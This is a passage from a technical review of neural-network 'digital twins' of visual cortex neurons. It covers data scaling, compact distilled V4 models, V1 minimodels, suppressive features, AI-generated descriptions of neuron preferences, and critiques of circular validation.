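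Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to the size of the dataset. *OmniMouse* tests the effect of dataset size on a larger scale, with more than 2.3 million neurons recorded from 73 mice in 323 sessions. It trains models of three sizes on 8, 16, 32, 64 and all 323 sessions, and tests every model on the same seven mice. In every task, accuracy rose with the number of sessions. For tasks that included the video, the 80-million-parameter model was still improving beyond 100 sessions.

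Making the model larger helped less. Accuracy improved up to 80 million parameters, but a model with 300 million did almost no better. Language models, by contrast, have usually improved mainly by getting larger, because their datasets are huge.

More training data steadily improves predictions, but it takes a large increase in data to produce a modest gain. In one task, the model had to forecast a second of activity from the video and the preceding second of activity. The single-trial correlation of a version with 5 million parameters rose from 0.25 with 8 sessions to 0.32 with 323, about 40 times as many. On the image-only track of the 2022 Sensorium contest, the 80-million-parameter model scored 0.37, against the winner's 0.33. On the main track of the 2023 contest, which used video, it scored 0.33 against 0.29. These are all single-trial correlations with no correction for noise, so they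 can be much lower than Wang and colleagues' scores even if the predictions are no worse.

Most of the added sessions came from mice outside the test, so they could improve only the parts of the model that all the neurons share. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, looked at other ways to spend money on data. They took over 600 networks that had learned visual tasks, mostly from photographs, and fitted readouts to eight sets of recordings from macaques and humans. For each recording set, they described the effect of pretraining with a curve of the form

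score = E − A (X + k)^(−α)

where X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computing, and the other letters are fitted constants. As X grows, the score approaches E and then hardly changes. All eight sets of recordings showed this plateau, and different designs of network ended up at similar levels.

Each doubling of the number of recorded neural responses used to fit the readout raised the score by roughly the same amount, and this made more difference than anything else the team varied. Retraining the networks partly on neural responses also helped, with no clear sign of a plateau, except on one noisy EEG dataset, where it made results slightly worse. Another afternoon of recording from the same neurons should therefore improve a task-driven twin noticeably, while another hundred million photographs would probably do little.

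### Hundreds of models with nearly the same score

Prediction scores have plateaued, which makes it difficult to choose between models. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within about 0.1 of one another, even though the networks differ widely in architecture and training objective. Their scores might be close because the networks are almost equally good copies, or because the test is too weak to separate good copies from bad ones.

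Some evidence suggests that the networks have a lot in common. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of activity across images, from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. Many of the dimensions appeared in network after network, and these shared dimensions matched human fMRI responses best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* likewise describes the structure that networks share as closer to visual cortex than the structure specific to each one. If any competent visual system has to learn these dimensions, that would help explain why so many networks predict the brain about equally well.

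But the same result suggests that the test is weak. If ten dimensions are enough for nearly the full score, two networks could differ in their other dimensions and still score almost the same. *Representation Biases* reports that networks tend to represent some features, often the simpler ones, much more strongly than others that they also use. A comparison dominated by the strongest features could miss the ones that matter for a particular computation. Chen and Bonner's brain data also came from fMRI, which reveals little about single neurons.

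The readout adds to the problem because ridge regression can weight thousands of features to best fit the neuron, so a network with the wrong features may still predict well. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter comparison between model and brain, which allows only the kinds of mapping needed to predict one animal's neurons from another's. They also map both from model to brain and from brain to model.

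To find such a mapping, they first simulated a population of "animals" with copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear regression was only moderately successful at predicting one copy's units from the same layer of another, because the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its summed input, distorts an otherwise nearly linear relation between the copies. A mapping that undoes this curve, applies a linear fit and then reapplies the curve predicted the units more accurately and distinguished the layers better. A flexible seven-layer network used as the mapping was about equally accurate but distinguished the layers less well. In recordings from mice and humans, Thobani and colleagues again found that a suitable mapping could predict accurately and still distinguish visual areas, so good prediction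 does not require a weak test.

At least part of the saturation comes from the prediction test itself. The most direct evidence is that models that predict equally well can perform differently on another test. Prince and colleagues found this when they used two such models to control neurons, and Lima and colleagues found it when they tested mouse twins on orientation. Models that differ like this can't be equally good copies. The shared dimensions are probably real as well, and they would explain why all the models pass the same undemanding test.

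### How a twin can pass with the wrong feature

A good score on held-out images shows that a twin has learned something that carries over to new images of the same kind, and has not just memorised noise. It doesn't show whether the twin responds to the same thing as the neuron. A poor score against a well-measured ceiling rules the twin out as a substitute for that neuron.

Suppose a neuron responds in proportion to the strength of curves in an image, regardless of texture, and that curve strength and texture strength have a correlation of 0.9 across photographs. A twin that used only texture would then get a normalised correlation of 0.9 on new photographs, or 81% of the explainable variance. That is better than any of the median scores in the mouse study. Testing the twin on ten thousand more photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because curves and texture would be correlated in those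 too. Its correlation would drop to zero on images in which the two varied independently.

Wang and colleagues' score of 0.55 on drifting Gabors may therefore be stronger evidence than a higher score on natural video. The experimenter sets a Gabor's position, direction and stripe width separately, which removes many of the correlations found in natural scenes. Some remain, and a patch of stripes contains few of the features that might excite a cell in a higher visual area. Images optimised to excite the twin are more likely to show that it responds to the wrong feature, but ordinary test sets contain almost none of these images.

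## How small a model can copy a neuron

Most twins are too large for a researcher to follow their computations from pixels to prediction and see whether they rely on curves or on texture. Cowley and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest model that still predicts a macaque V4 neuron well. They began with a model of 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and ended with a separate model for each neuron, each with about 5,000 times fewer parameters. In Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026), Cowley says that such a model would fit in an email.

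Abbasi-Asl and Yu had already compressed V4 models in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* (2020), because it was hard to give each neuron a short list of features when the models had hundreds of filters.

### The large model

In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, a 2023 preprint of the study, Cowley, Stan and colleagues report recording from three monkeys through electrode arrays implanted in V4. They showed each image for 100 milliseconds and counted spikes for 100 milliseconds, starting 50 milliseconds after the image appeared. The training data came from 44 sessions with about 50 neurons each and covered about 78,000 different images.

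The large model first passes an image through part of ResNet-50, an object-recognition network whose weights stay fixed. Each of 25 smaller networks then predicts the neurons' responses from ResNet-50's features, and the model averages the predictions. The 25 networks start from different random weights and overfit the data in different ways, so averaging cancels some of their errors. All the recording sessions share these networks, but each session has its own readouts because the team could not be sure of finding the same cells from day to day.

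Between sessions, the team used active learning to choose some of the next photographs and showed the monkeys "gaudy" images. Models trained on these images predicted responses to ordinary photographs better than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen photographs.

### Distillation and pruning

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which here was the ensemble. For each of 219 neurons from four test sessions, the team fitted a readout to the ensemble, using half of that session's images. They then ran 12 million photographs from Flickr through the ensemble and trained the student, a small network with five layers of 100 filters, using only the ensemble's predictions for that neuron and no recorded responses.

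The team then pruned the student by removing filters that contributed little. They passed 5,000 photographs through it and measured how much each filter's output varied. In each layer, they removed as many of the least variable filters as they could while keeping 90% of the variance in the layer's original output. They worked from the last layer back to the first, then retrained what was left. They stopped pruning when accuracy had fallen 5% relative to the ensemble. The median compact model had 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble.

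| Model | Median share of explainable variance |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.60 |
| Compact models | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 features with a linear readout | 0.45 |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 0.11 |

These scores come from the preprint. The abstract of the published paper repeats the figures of 60 million and 5,000 but describes the accuracy only as "comparable", without a score. *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's press release about the published paper, gives the large model's lead over its competitors as more than 30%, while the preprint gives about 50%. Both figures fit the preprint's scores, since 0.60 is a third higher than the best competitor's 0.45 and 50% higher than 0.40, which is typical of such models. The release also gives the compression as about 1,000-fold instead of 5,000-fold. The lower figure may be based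 on the number of filters, since 150,000 is roughly 900 times 164.

The network that scored 0.11 had the same design as the successful student but far less training data. Its layers and readout contain about 136,000 weights, while a recording session supplies only about 2,000 images. With 68 weights for every image, the network can fit the noise in the recordings and learn little else. An untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, scored slightly higher at 0.13. The student was trained on 12 million images, or 88 for every weight.

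The teacher's predictions are also free of the noise that varies from one showing to the next, and they draw on dozens of other recording sessions and the photographs used to train ResNet-50 to recognise objects. So the small network was always able to approximate the neuron well, but 2,000 noisy examples were not enough to find the right weights.

However, distillation adds no new measurements, so if the ensemble is wrong about a neuron, the student learns the same mistake. The compact models did poorly on the same neurons as the ensemble, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of prediction scores. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, used a V4 twin built by distilling a large teacher into a compact student. Its developers then trained the student further on the recordings, which could correct some of these mistakes.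 But each of the twin's outputs copies a patch of cortex 90 micrometres wide, not a single cell.

### Tests on living neurons

Cowley and colleagues then used the compact models to choose or design images and showed these to two of the monkeys in later sessions. Because the cells near an electrode may change between days, the team paired each recorded neuron with whichever compact model best predicted its responses to the other images in the session. The tests therefore sometimes used a model trained on a different cell.

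| Images shown | Compared with | Average change in response |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs the model ranked highest out of 500,000 | Random photographs | +137% |
| Images synthesised to excite the model | Random photographs | +153% |
| Photographs altered slightly to raise the response | The unaltered photographs | +84% |
| Photographs altered slightly to lower the response | The unaltered photographs | −33% |
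| Exciting photographs with patches blurred where the model predicted the largest drop | The unblurred photographs | −46% |
| Exciting photographs with random patches blurred | The unblurred photographs | −4% |

The slightly altered photographs are adversarial images, made by following the model's gradient while keeping the average change to about 4% of the full brightness range. They looked much like the originals, yet they moved the neurons' firing in the predicted direction. The blurring experiment is even better evidence because it had a control. Blurring an equally large area in random places did almost nothing, so the models must have identified the parts of the photograph the neuron was responding to. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports that the images the models picked as most exciting drove neurons to respond more strongly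 than they did to 98% of random pictures.

The models were much worse at predicting how strongly a neuron would respond to a synthesised image. On average, they predicted about 112 more spikes per second for the synthesised images than for the best photographs, but the living neurons responded about equally to both. Across neurons, the models' predictions had an R² (not corrected for noise) of 0.2 for the best photographs and −26 for the synthesised images. An R² of −26 means the squared error was 27 times as large as it would be from always guessing the average response.

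Cowley and colleagues had expected some failure of this kind, since the search favours images whose responses the model overestimates. They still conclude that the compact models accurately capture neurons' preferences, even for images well outside the training distribution. That conclusion is fair for which images excite a cell, but the models' predictions of how strongly the cell will respond are unreliable. The result is also useful in practice, because a search of half a million photographs found images that worked as well as synthetic ones.

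### Shared filters and a consolidation step

Pruning left the compact models with similar shapes. The first three layers kept about 50 filters each, and the later layers only 5 to 10. Cowley and colleagues call this sudden narrowing the consolidation step. To check whether it came from pruning the last layers first, they pruned in the opposite order. The median model then had 264 filters instead of 164, but the narrowing was still there.

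The early layers were also similar across the compact models, both in their filters and in their activity on 10,000 photographs. But the models' outputs differed, with an average squared correlation of only 0.11 between the predictions of two models. This suggests that V4 neurons could use a common set of simple features and differ mainly in how they combine them.

To test this, the team built a model in which all 219 neurons shared their first three layers. Ten filters per shared layer were enough to predict the neurons' responses better than ResNet-50's features did, and accuracy began to level off at about 50 filters. Freezing the filters at random values made the predictions worse, so accuracy also depended on which filters the model used.

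The published study extends the compression to V1 and to inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area involved in recognising objects. According to ScienceBlog, the models need five shared filters for V1, about ten for V4 and sixty for IT. In the preprint, the V4 model overtook ResNet-50 at ten filters. The V1 and IT figures may be similar thresholds, in which case matching the best models would take more filters.

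### How one model detects dots

The team examined one compact model in detail because the images that produced its strongest responses were full of dots. It responded most to three or four small dots towards the right of the image. The model had no filter that was excited by light in the middle and inhibited by light around it, or the reverse, although such a filter is the obvious way to build a dot detector.

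To find out where its preference for small dots came from, the team switched off one filter at a time and calculated

Σ(r′ − r)² / Σr²

Here r is the intact model's response to a dot of a given size and r′ is the response with the filter off, each measured relative to its average over all sizes. The result is 0 if switching off the filter changes nothing, and 1 if the model then responds equally to every size. One filter in layer 4 scored close to 1, but no single filter in layer 3 had a strong effect. The team could switch off about 40 of the 54 filters in layer 3 together before the preference began to disappear. They looked closely at the dozen that mattered most and found six that carried out a simple computation. The others seemed to be redundant or to have weaker effects.

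Four of the six filters respond to the curved corners of a dot, one filter for each corner. The other two are inhibitory and respond to long edges. Together they make the model select for size. In an example with invented numbers, each corner filter adds 3 where it finds its corner. With a small dot, the four outputs fall on the same spot and add up to 12. The dot has no long edges, so the inhibitory filters subtract only 1 each, leaving 10. With a large dot, the corners are far apart and no spot receives more than 3. The long edges make each inhibitory filter subtract 4, so the total is negative, and the model sets negative values to zero. A tiny dot barely activates the corner filters, so the total is small even without inhibition.

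The preference for several dots arises later, in layer 5 and the readout. Some filters in layer 5 spread excitation around the detected dots, while others spread inhibition over a smaller area, so the remaining excitation forms an outline around the whole group. The readout has excitatory weights in a ring that matches the outline of several dots. The outline of one dot is too small for the ring, and the outline of many dots is too large.

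Cowley and colleagues also looked for real dot detectors. They chose five other compact models that preferred dots and showed dots of different sizes, numbers and positions to the five neurons that best matched them. As expected, the neurons had preferred positions, sizes and numbers. Two neurons responded most to a single dot, one responded most to a pair, and the other two responded most to three or more. In one case, the neuron responded no more strongly to the synthesised images than to random photographs, either because the electrodes had lost the original cell or because the model was wrong. These recordings are good evidence that V4 contains dot-selective cells. However, they did not test whether the cells use corners and edges to find the dots, and the model in the walk-through copied a neuron in a different monkey.

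### Two layers for V1

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, built small models of V1 more directly, by starting with a network of four convolutional layers and removing parts as long as accuracy held up. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, the 2025 paper on this work, reports that mouse models with one, two, three and four layers captured 61%, 71%, 73% and 73% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for a linear-nonlinear model. For the 166 macaque neurons that Cadena and colleagues had recorded, a two-layer model did as well as a four-layer one, at 56%. The best earlier model of those neurons used five layers of VGG-19 and reached 50%.

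The first layer could have as few as 16 filters, most of them striped patches or spots with a contrasting surround. A single model shared by all the neurons needed 320 filters in its second layer. The team suspected that each neuron used only a few of these, so they kept the first layer fixed and fitted a separate "minimodel" to each neuron, with a penalty that pushed most of the readout weights to zero. The minimodels had an average of 32 second-layer filters for mouse neurons and 7 for monkey neurons, with no loss of accuracy.

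| | V4 compact model | Mouse V1 minimodel | Monkey V1 minimodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Filters | 164 in total (median) | 16, then about 32 | 16, then about 7 |
| Explainable variance captured | 55% (median) | 71% (mean) | 56% (mean) |
| Training targets | Ensemble's predictions for 12 million images | Recorded responses | Recorded responses |

The comparison shows that a small model can sometimes learn from recordings without a teacher. Each mouse saw about 27,500 to 48,000 training images, many more than a V4 session allows. The monkeys saw fewer than 6,000, which was apparently enough for a two-layer model of a simpler area. The percentages can't be used to rank the copies, because the neurons, images and measures differ.

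Du and colleagues also found that showing more images helped a great deal, but fitting more neurons together hardly helped. The second result surprised them, since a shared core usually helps. But the large benefit that Klindt and colleagues found came from simulations with as few as 256 stimuli. A shared core may add little when there are thousands of images per neuron.

The team used the minimodels to study texture invariance. They showed mice many crops of 16 textures and measured how much each neuron's responses depended on the texture rather than the particular crop. In the minimodels, this invariance appeared mostly at the readout, which pools features over an area of the image, rather than building up gradually from layer to layer. The team predicts that the inputs to a V1 neuron have very little texture invariance. New sensors that record a cell's inputs might be able to test this.

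### What simplicity costs

One argument holds that a model of neurons can be accurate, simple or general, but not all three. The minimodels fit this description. Their second layer could shrink from 320 filters to 32 only because each model had to copy a single neuron.

The 5,000-fold compression in V4 also compares a model of one neuron with an ensemble that predicts all 219. At about 12,000 parameters each, compact models for all 219 neurons add up to 2.6 million parameters, 23 times fewer than the ensemble. For 5,000 neurons, compact models would save no parameters unless they shared their early filters.

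The ensemble is also less general than its score suggests. The test sessions used the same implanted arrays as the training sessions, so some of the test neurons were probably in the training data. When Cowley and colleagues tried the ensemble on V4 recordings from another laboratory, its large advantage over ResNet-50's features almost disappeared, with scores of 0.62 for the ensemble and 0.60 for ResNet-50.

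The trade-off doesn't always hold, though. ResNet-50 is about 500 times larger than a compact model but predicts the team's V4 neurons less accurately. A modeller has to choose between accuracy and simplicity only after removing the parts of a network that don't help predict the neuron's responses.

### From a small model to a circuit

The compact models predict a V4 neuron this well without millions of parameters, but that doesn't establish that the neuron computes its response in the same way. Mitya Chklovskii, a neuroscientist at the Flatiron Institute who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public that the model could help explain the brain if it really replicates strategies found in nature.

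There are some reasons to think it does. The shared early filters resemble the features that cells in V1 and V2 are known to prefer, and it would be efficient for many V4 cells to use the same inputs. Similarly, in the minimodels, a first layer taken from one mouse worked just as well for another.

But a small model's details depend partly on its designers' choices. Changing the order of pruning added 100 filters to the median V4 model. In V1, the number of layers that seemed necessary depended on the readout. With the Sensorium design, which reads features at a single point, accuracy on the same mouse neurons kept rising noticeably up to the third layer because the extra layers made up for the lack of pooling. The compression method can also matter. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* compares three ways of compressing models of human fMRI responses, and each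 improved predictions in a different set of visual areas.

The consolidation step still appeared when the pruning order changed, which supports the finding. However, all the V4 students had the same five layers and had to reduce an image to one number, so they had to narrow somewhere. Training students with three or eight layers would show whether the position of the narrowing depends on the design. The students also used only simple convolutional layers. Cowley and colleagues suggest that adding mechanisms known from the cortex, such as feedback or divisive normalisation, in which neighbouring activity scales a cell's response down, might produce even smaller models. If so, the smallest convolutional model is not the simplest account of the neuron, and its filters may be approximating some other mechanism. A student can also reproduce its teacher's outputs through different steps, and the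 teacher here misses about 40% of the explainable variance.

The dot detector is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Matt Smith, one of the study's senior authors, similarly says in Pecchia, *Small models, big insights into vision*, that small models give researchers intuition and ideas to test in the laboratory. If the model is right, a dot-selective V4 cell is excited by cells that prefer corners and inhibited, perhaps through other cells, by those that prefer long edges. Researchers could look for these connections with anatomical tracing. They could also silence the cells that prefer long edges, which should make the V4 cell respond more strongly to large dots.

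## Hypotheses tested on the twin alone

Some studies test their hypotheses mainly or only on the twin. Their results describe the twin, but apply to the neuron only if the twin's errors didn't produce them.

### Three kinds of experiment

The simplest experiment is screening, in which a researcher runs many images through the twin and ranks them by predicted response. Karantzas and colleagues screened 1,281,167 photographs from ImageNet and, separately, 200,000 computer-rendered scenes, then looked at the images at the top and bottom of each neuron's ranking. Before screening, they masked every image so that only the area around the receptive fields remained, then rescaled it to a fixed overall contrast. Without the rescaling, high-contrast photographs might have filled the top of the ranking whatever they showed.

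Screening can only find images that are already in the collection. Synthesis avoids this limit by using the twin's gradients to build an image from random noise. In its simplest form, each step is

x ← x + η ∇f(x)

where f(x) is the twin's prediction for image x, ∇f(x) is its gradient and η is the step size. The program also holds the contrast fixed, since it could otherwise raise the response just by making the image stronger. After 256 steps, Karantzas and colleagues had an approximation to the neuron's most exciting input. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it leads to the least exciting input. For V4, they also fixed the balance of coarse and fine detail at the average for 10,000 photographs, so that the images stayed somewhat realistic.

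If a neuron takes a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x, its most and least exciting images can be found without a search. Among images of equal contrast, the most exciting is proportional to w, and the least exciting is its photographic negative, proportional to −w. If a twin's least exciting input is some other coherent pattern, the twin must be computing something more complicated than a weighted sum.

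The third kind of experiment varies one property of an image and holds the rest fixed. Bian and colleagues did this with their V4 twin, whose outputs each copy a small patch of cortex. They rendered solid objects under five lighting directions without changing the shape, pose, material or background. For comparison, they filled the same outlines with flat grey of matching brightness. They scored each patch's preference as

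(R_solid − R_flat) / max(R_solid, R_flat)

where each R is the patch's strongest response to images of that type. A patch that gives 10 to the best solid object and 6 to the best flat one scores 0.4. A plain grey shape might produce a weak response just because it contains so little, so the team added flat shapes filled with noise or blobs.

Earlier recording studies had tested V4 cells for shape against texture, or for solid against flat surfaces, but had not tested the same cells for both. With the twin, Bian and colleagues could run both tests on every patch. Patches that preferred outlined shapes also tended to prefer solid surfaces, and patches that preferred texture tended to prefer flat ones.

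If a twin relies on texture where its neuron relies on curves, an experiment like this will still produce a wrong result, but the result will be clear, and a physiologist can then check it by showing the same images to an animal.

### Features that excite and features that suppress

Textbooks describe a visual neuron as nearly silent until its preferred pattern appears. Karantzas and colleagues used screening and synthesis to find the images predicted to produce the weakest responses.

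The team began with 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons, and kept those whose twins' predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the average responses to repeated test images. That left 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of the V4 neurons, or 205 cells. A neuron that hardly fires at rest cannot fire much less, so the team also calculated the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses. Skewness is high when most images have little effect and a few have a very strong one. Neurons with a skewness below 2 tended to fire more while the screen was blank. The team called these neurons non-sparse, and they made up 168 of the 205 V4 cells. The team chose the cutoff for convenience, because the neurons formed a continuum.

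In non-sparse V1 neurons, the most exciting images contained edges and gratings, as expected. The least exciting images also had a consistent structure, but they differed from the most exciting ones in several ways, including orientation, stripe width and texture. The twins' results matched neither of the two classical types of V1 cell, which the team simulated for comparison. A simulated simple cell responded least to its preferred pattern with light and dark shifted, much as the weighted-sum example predicts. A simulated complex cell, which ignores such shifts, had no consistent least exciting image.

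V4 neurons preferred more elaborate features, such as curved contours, particular colour combinations or eye-like shapes. Other, equally specific patterns suppressed them. The team measured the similarity between images with DreamSim, a model trained to match human similarity judgements. For all 168 non-sparse V4 neurons, the ten least exciting images resembled one another more than they resembled random images, and so did the ten most exciting. Images that strongly excited one neuron also tended to excite or suppress others, including neurons in the other monkey. The team found the same general pattern in three visual areas of the mouse.

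Karantzas and colleagues conclude that many neurons respond along an axis, with one feature at the exciting end and another at the suppressing end. To test this in V4, they scored each of about 200,000 rendered scenes on its similarity to the neuron's most exciting image and on its similarity to the least exciting one. A linear fit on these two scores explained an average of 23% of the variance in the twin's predicted responses for non-sparse neurons, compared with 4% when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing either image alone also made the fit worse, so both features matter. But the axis leaves about three quarters of the variance in the twin's predictions unexplained, and those predictions are themselves imperfect.

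The recordings offer a limited check. For each neuron, the team took the test image with the lowest predicted response and looked up the living cell's recorded response to it. That response was typically below baseline in non-sparse neurons, but could rank almost anywhere in sparse ones. So images that the twins pick out suppress real cells. However, the lowest of 75 or 150 test images is a much milder case than the lowest of 1.2 million.

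A reviewer of Karantzas and colleagues raised this problem, noting that nobody had validated the responses to the larger image set. The reviewer also worried that the twins captured only half of the V4 neurons, and pointed out that physiologists already knew of suppression tuned to particular images. If the effect was real, the reviewer added, it should also be visible in the recorded responses to thousands of photographs. The team revised the text but ran no new analyses. They softened a claim about contrast, because images with the same total contrast can differ in effective contrast for a nonlinear cell. They attributed the poor V4 predictions partly to cropping the images and ignoring the pictures shown just before. The journal still called the evidence "compelling" in its assessment.

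That seems fair for the general claim. Karantzas and colleagues cite separate V4 recordings in which Rabia Gondur and colleagues found neurons with both preferred and "anti-preferred" images, so the evidence that the effect exists doesn't depend on these twins. The twins matter much more for identifying which feature suppresses a particular neuron. Karantzas and colleagues have not yet worked out how a neuron's two features are related, and they saw no consistent opposition between them.

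### Turning preferences into words

A person looking at 15 photographs that excite a neuron still has to guess what they have in common. Lad and colleagues automated both the guess and the test of that guess, using twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons.

The team first had Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles text and images, write a long caption for each photograph. They asked for enough detail about colours, textures, positions and lighting for someone to recreate the picture from the words alone. To check the captions, they gave some to an image generator, Imagen 4.0, and confirmed that the new pictures were more like the originals than like unrelated photographs.

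For each neuron, the team used the twin to find the 15 most exciting photographs out of 1.2 million. Gemini read only their captions and wrote one paragraph on what the neuron responds to, what can vary without affecting the response, and where and how large the feature should be. The team chose captions because current models compare many texts more reliably than many images. For non-sparse neurons, they repeated the process with the 15 least exciting photographs. Gemini described one V4 neuron as responding to a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

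Gemini then wrote 15 prompts from each description, for different scenes that should all contain the feature, and Imagen generated the pictures. Image generators are poor at placing things exactly, so a program tried many rotations, small shifts and small size changes for each picture and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. The twin's response to the best picture determined whether the description passed. As a control, the team applied the same search to random photographs.

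| Area and type of description | Threshold among 1.2 million photographs | Neurons that passed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
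| V1, exciting | Above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The descriptions of what suppresses a neuron did worst in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be too coarse to specify exact orientations and stripe widths, or that too many unrelated patterns suppress a V1 neuron for one paragraph to cover.

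The control is probably too easy to beat. Each neuron had 15 generated pictures and passed if any one of them did. Fifteen random photographs would include at least one above the 95th percentile 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without the search over rotations, so the control rate of 8.8% can't be the success rate for the best of 15. The 99th percentile is a better guide, because 15 random photographs would reach it only 14% of the time, far below 84.4%, although the search would raise the 14% by an unknown amount. The descriptions almost certainly contain information about the twins, but less than the gap in the table suggests.

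Passing is also easier than matching the original photographs, because about 64,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above the 95th percentile and the description came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the generated pictures with those 15 directly. Testing each neuron with pictures made from other neurons' descriptions would be another useful control. Some of those pictures might pass too, since Karantzas and colleagues found that images that excite one neuron often excite others.

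The team used a less direct test of whether the descriptions distinguish between neurons. They calculated how similar each pair of neurons was in its responses to exciting images, and how similar the pair's descriptions were. The correlation between these two similarities was 0.36 across V4 pairs and 0.23 across V1 pairs. Both are far above chance, so neurons with similar preferences tend to get similar descriptions, but the descriptions omit much of what distinguishes one neuron from another.

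### The circularity objection

Lad and colleagues used the same twins to choose the photographs each description was based on and to test whether the description was right. If a twin mispredicts its neuron's responses, the error can go undetected at every step. Suppose again that a neuron responds to curves and its twin to texture. Screening finds strongly textured photographs, the captions mention the texture, and Gemini generates a description saying that the neuron prefers texture. Imagen then generates textured scenes, and the twin responds strongly to them, so the false description passes the test.

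Even when a twin is broadly accurate, screening images on it tends to select those whose responses it overestimates. Suppose the twin's prediction is the neuron's true response plus an unrelated error, and the response and the error have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. The twin's predictions then have a respectable correlation of 0.71 with the true responses. But images predicted to raise the firing rate by 40 spikes per second above average actually raise it by only 20 on average, and error accounts for the rest. Retesting the images on the same twin would not reveal this, because it would predict 40 again.

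One reply to this objection is that researchers exclude inaccurate twins. Both studies required a correlation above 0.4 with the averaged responses, but a twin that only just passes accounts for 16% of the variance in those averages. That is a low threshold for an experiment that depends on the most extreme predictions. A higher threshold would help, but it would remove more V4 neurons, and it still wouldn't exclude the twin that responds to texture, because that twin predicts responses to ordinary photographs well.

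A better reply is to test the images on a second twin. In the example above, a second twin with equally large but unrelated errors would predict the correct increase of about 20 spikes per second. If the two twins' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second would predict an increase of 36, and comparing them would be little help in finding the first twin's error.

Karantzas and colleagues checked their results with a second twin. In V1, the two twins had the same design but were trained separately. In V4, one twin was built on a fixed object-recognition network, and the other had a different design and learned entirely from the neural recordings because, as they told a reviewer, two twins built on the same fixed network would not have been independent. In both areas, the second twin also placed the exciting images near the top of its predictions for 200,000 rendered scenes and the suppressing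 images near the bottom.

The agreement between the twins makes it unlikely that the results come from a peculiarity of one network, especially in V4. Karantzas and colleagues also say that the agreement reflects the neurons' true selectivity, but it doesn't establish this, because both twins learned from the same cells' responses to the same photographs. If curves and texture always occurred together in those photographs, both twins could respond to texture even if the neurons respond to curves. A second twin trained on the same cells' responses to different images, such as artificial shapes, would be a stronger check.

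Lad and colleagues' generated pictures address a different kind of error. A twin may respond strongly to a faint pattern that no person would notice, but a description in words can't easily reproduce that pattern in a new picture. If the twin still responds strongly to pictures generated from a description, the description is therefore unlikely to depend on such patterns. It can still reflect an error that words can describe, such as one involving "texture".

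The new pictures are also less independent than they seem. The screening photographs came from ImageNet, and the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin's core all overlap heavily with it. Lad and colleagues warn that features common in ImageNet may be easy for all of these models to describe, draw and predict, which would raise the success rate whether or not the neuron responds strongly to those features. They argue that the random photographs have the same advantage and still do much worse. This difference shows that the descriptions are specific, but they may be specific to the twin's selectivity rather than the neuron's.

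The descriptions agree with earlier recordings from real neurons, which supports the method in general but can't confirm the description of any one cell. The V1 descriptions mention oriented edges and stripe widths, which physiologists established decades ago without twins, and the V4 descriptions mention curvature, texture and colour. Lad and colleagues also cite a study that two of them worked on, which tested similar twins' predictions in living monkeys. They call direct tests of their own descriptions an essential next step.

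### How far different twins agree

How much a second twin adds depends on how often twins disagree. Lima and colleagues found internal differences between twins that were almost equally accurate, so a hypothesis taken from one twin may depend on that twin's design. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) tested on a large scale whether models agree on which changes to an image leave the response the same.

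Their models predict human fMRI signals in V1 and hV4, the human counterpart of V4. Each model combines one of 80 image classifiers with a readout for each voxel, the small block of tissue that one fMRI measurement covers. The team built a model for each combination of classifier, person and brain area, which made 1,280 models across eight people and two areas. They grouped the classifiers into 15 families by architecture, such as VGG, ResNet and MobileNet.

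Two images are metamers for a model if they look different but produce the same response. To make one, the team started with noise and adjusted the pixels until every model in a family predicted nearly the same responses to it as to a chosen photograph. They made 9,000 metamers this way and ran them through the models of every family. They scored the error as

error = (squared change in predicted responses) / (average squared difference between unrelated photographs)

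An error of 0 means that the new model makes the same predictions for the metamer and the original. An error of 1 means that its predictions for the two differ as much as its predictions for two unrelated photographs.

The error averaged 0.087 within the family that a metamer was made for and 0.413 in other families. So when one family's models predict almost no change in the brain's response, another's typically predict a large one. The error within families is low partly because the team had optimised the metamers for those models, so the error across families is more informative. The pattern of disagreement was also stable, with a reliability of 0.977 between different sets of target photographs, and it was broadly similar when the team used models fitted to other people's brains.

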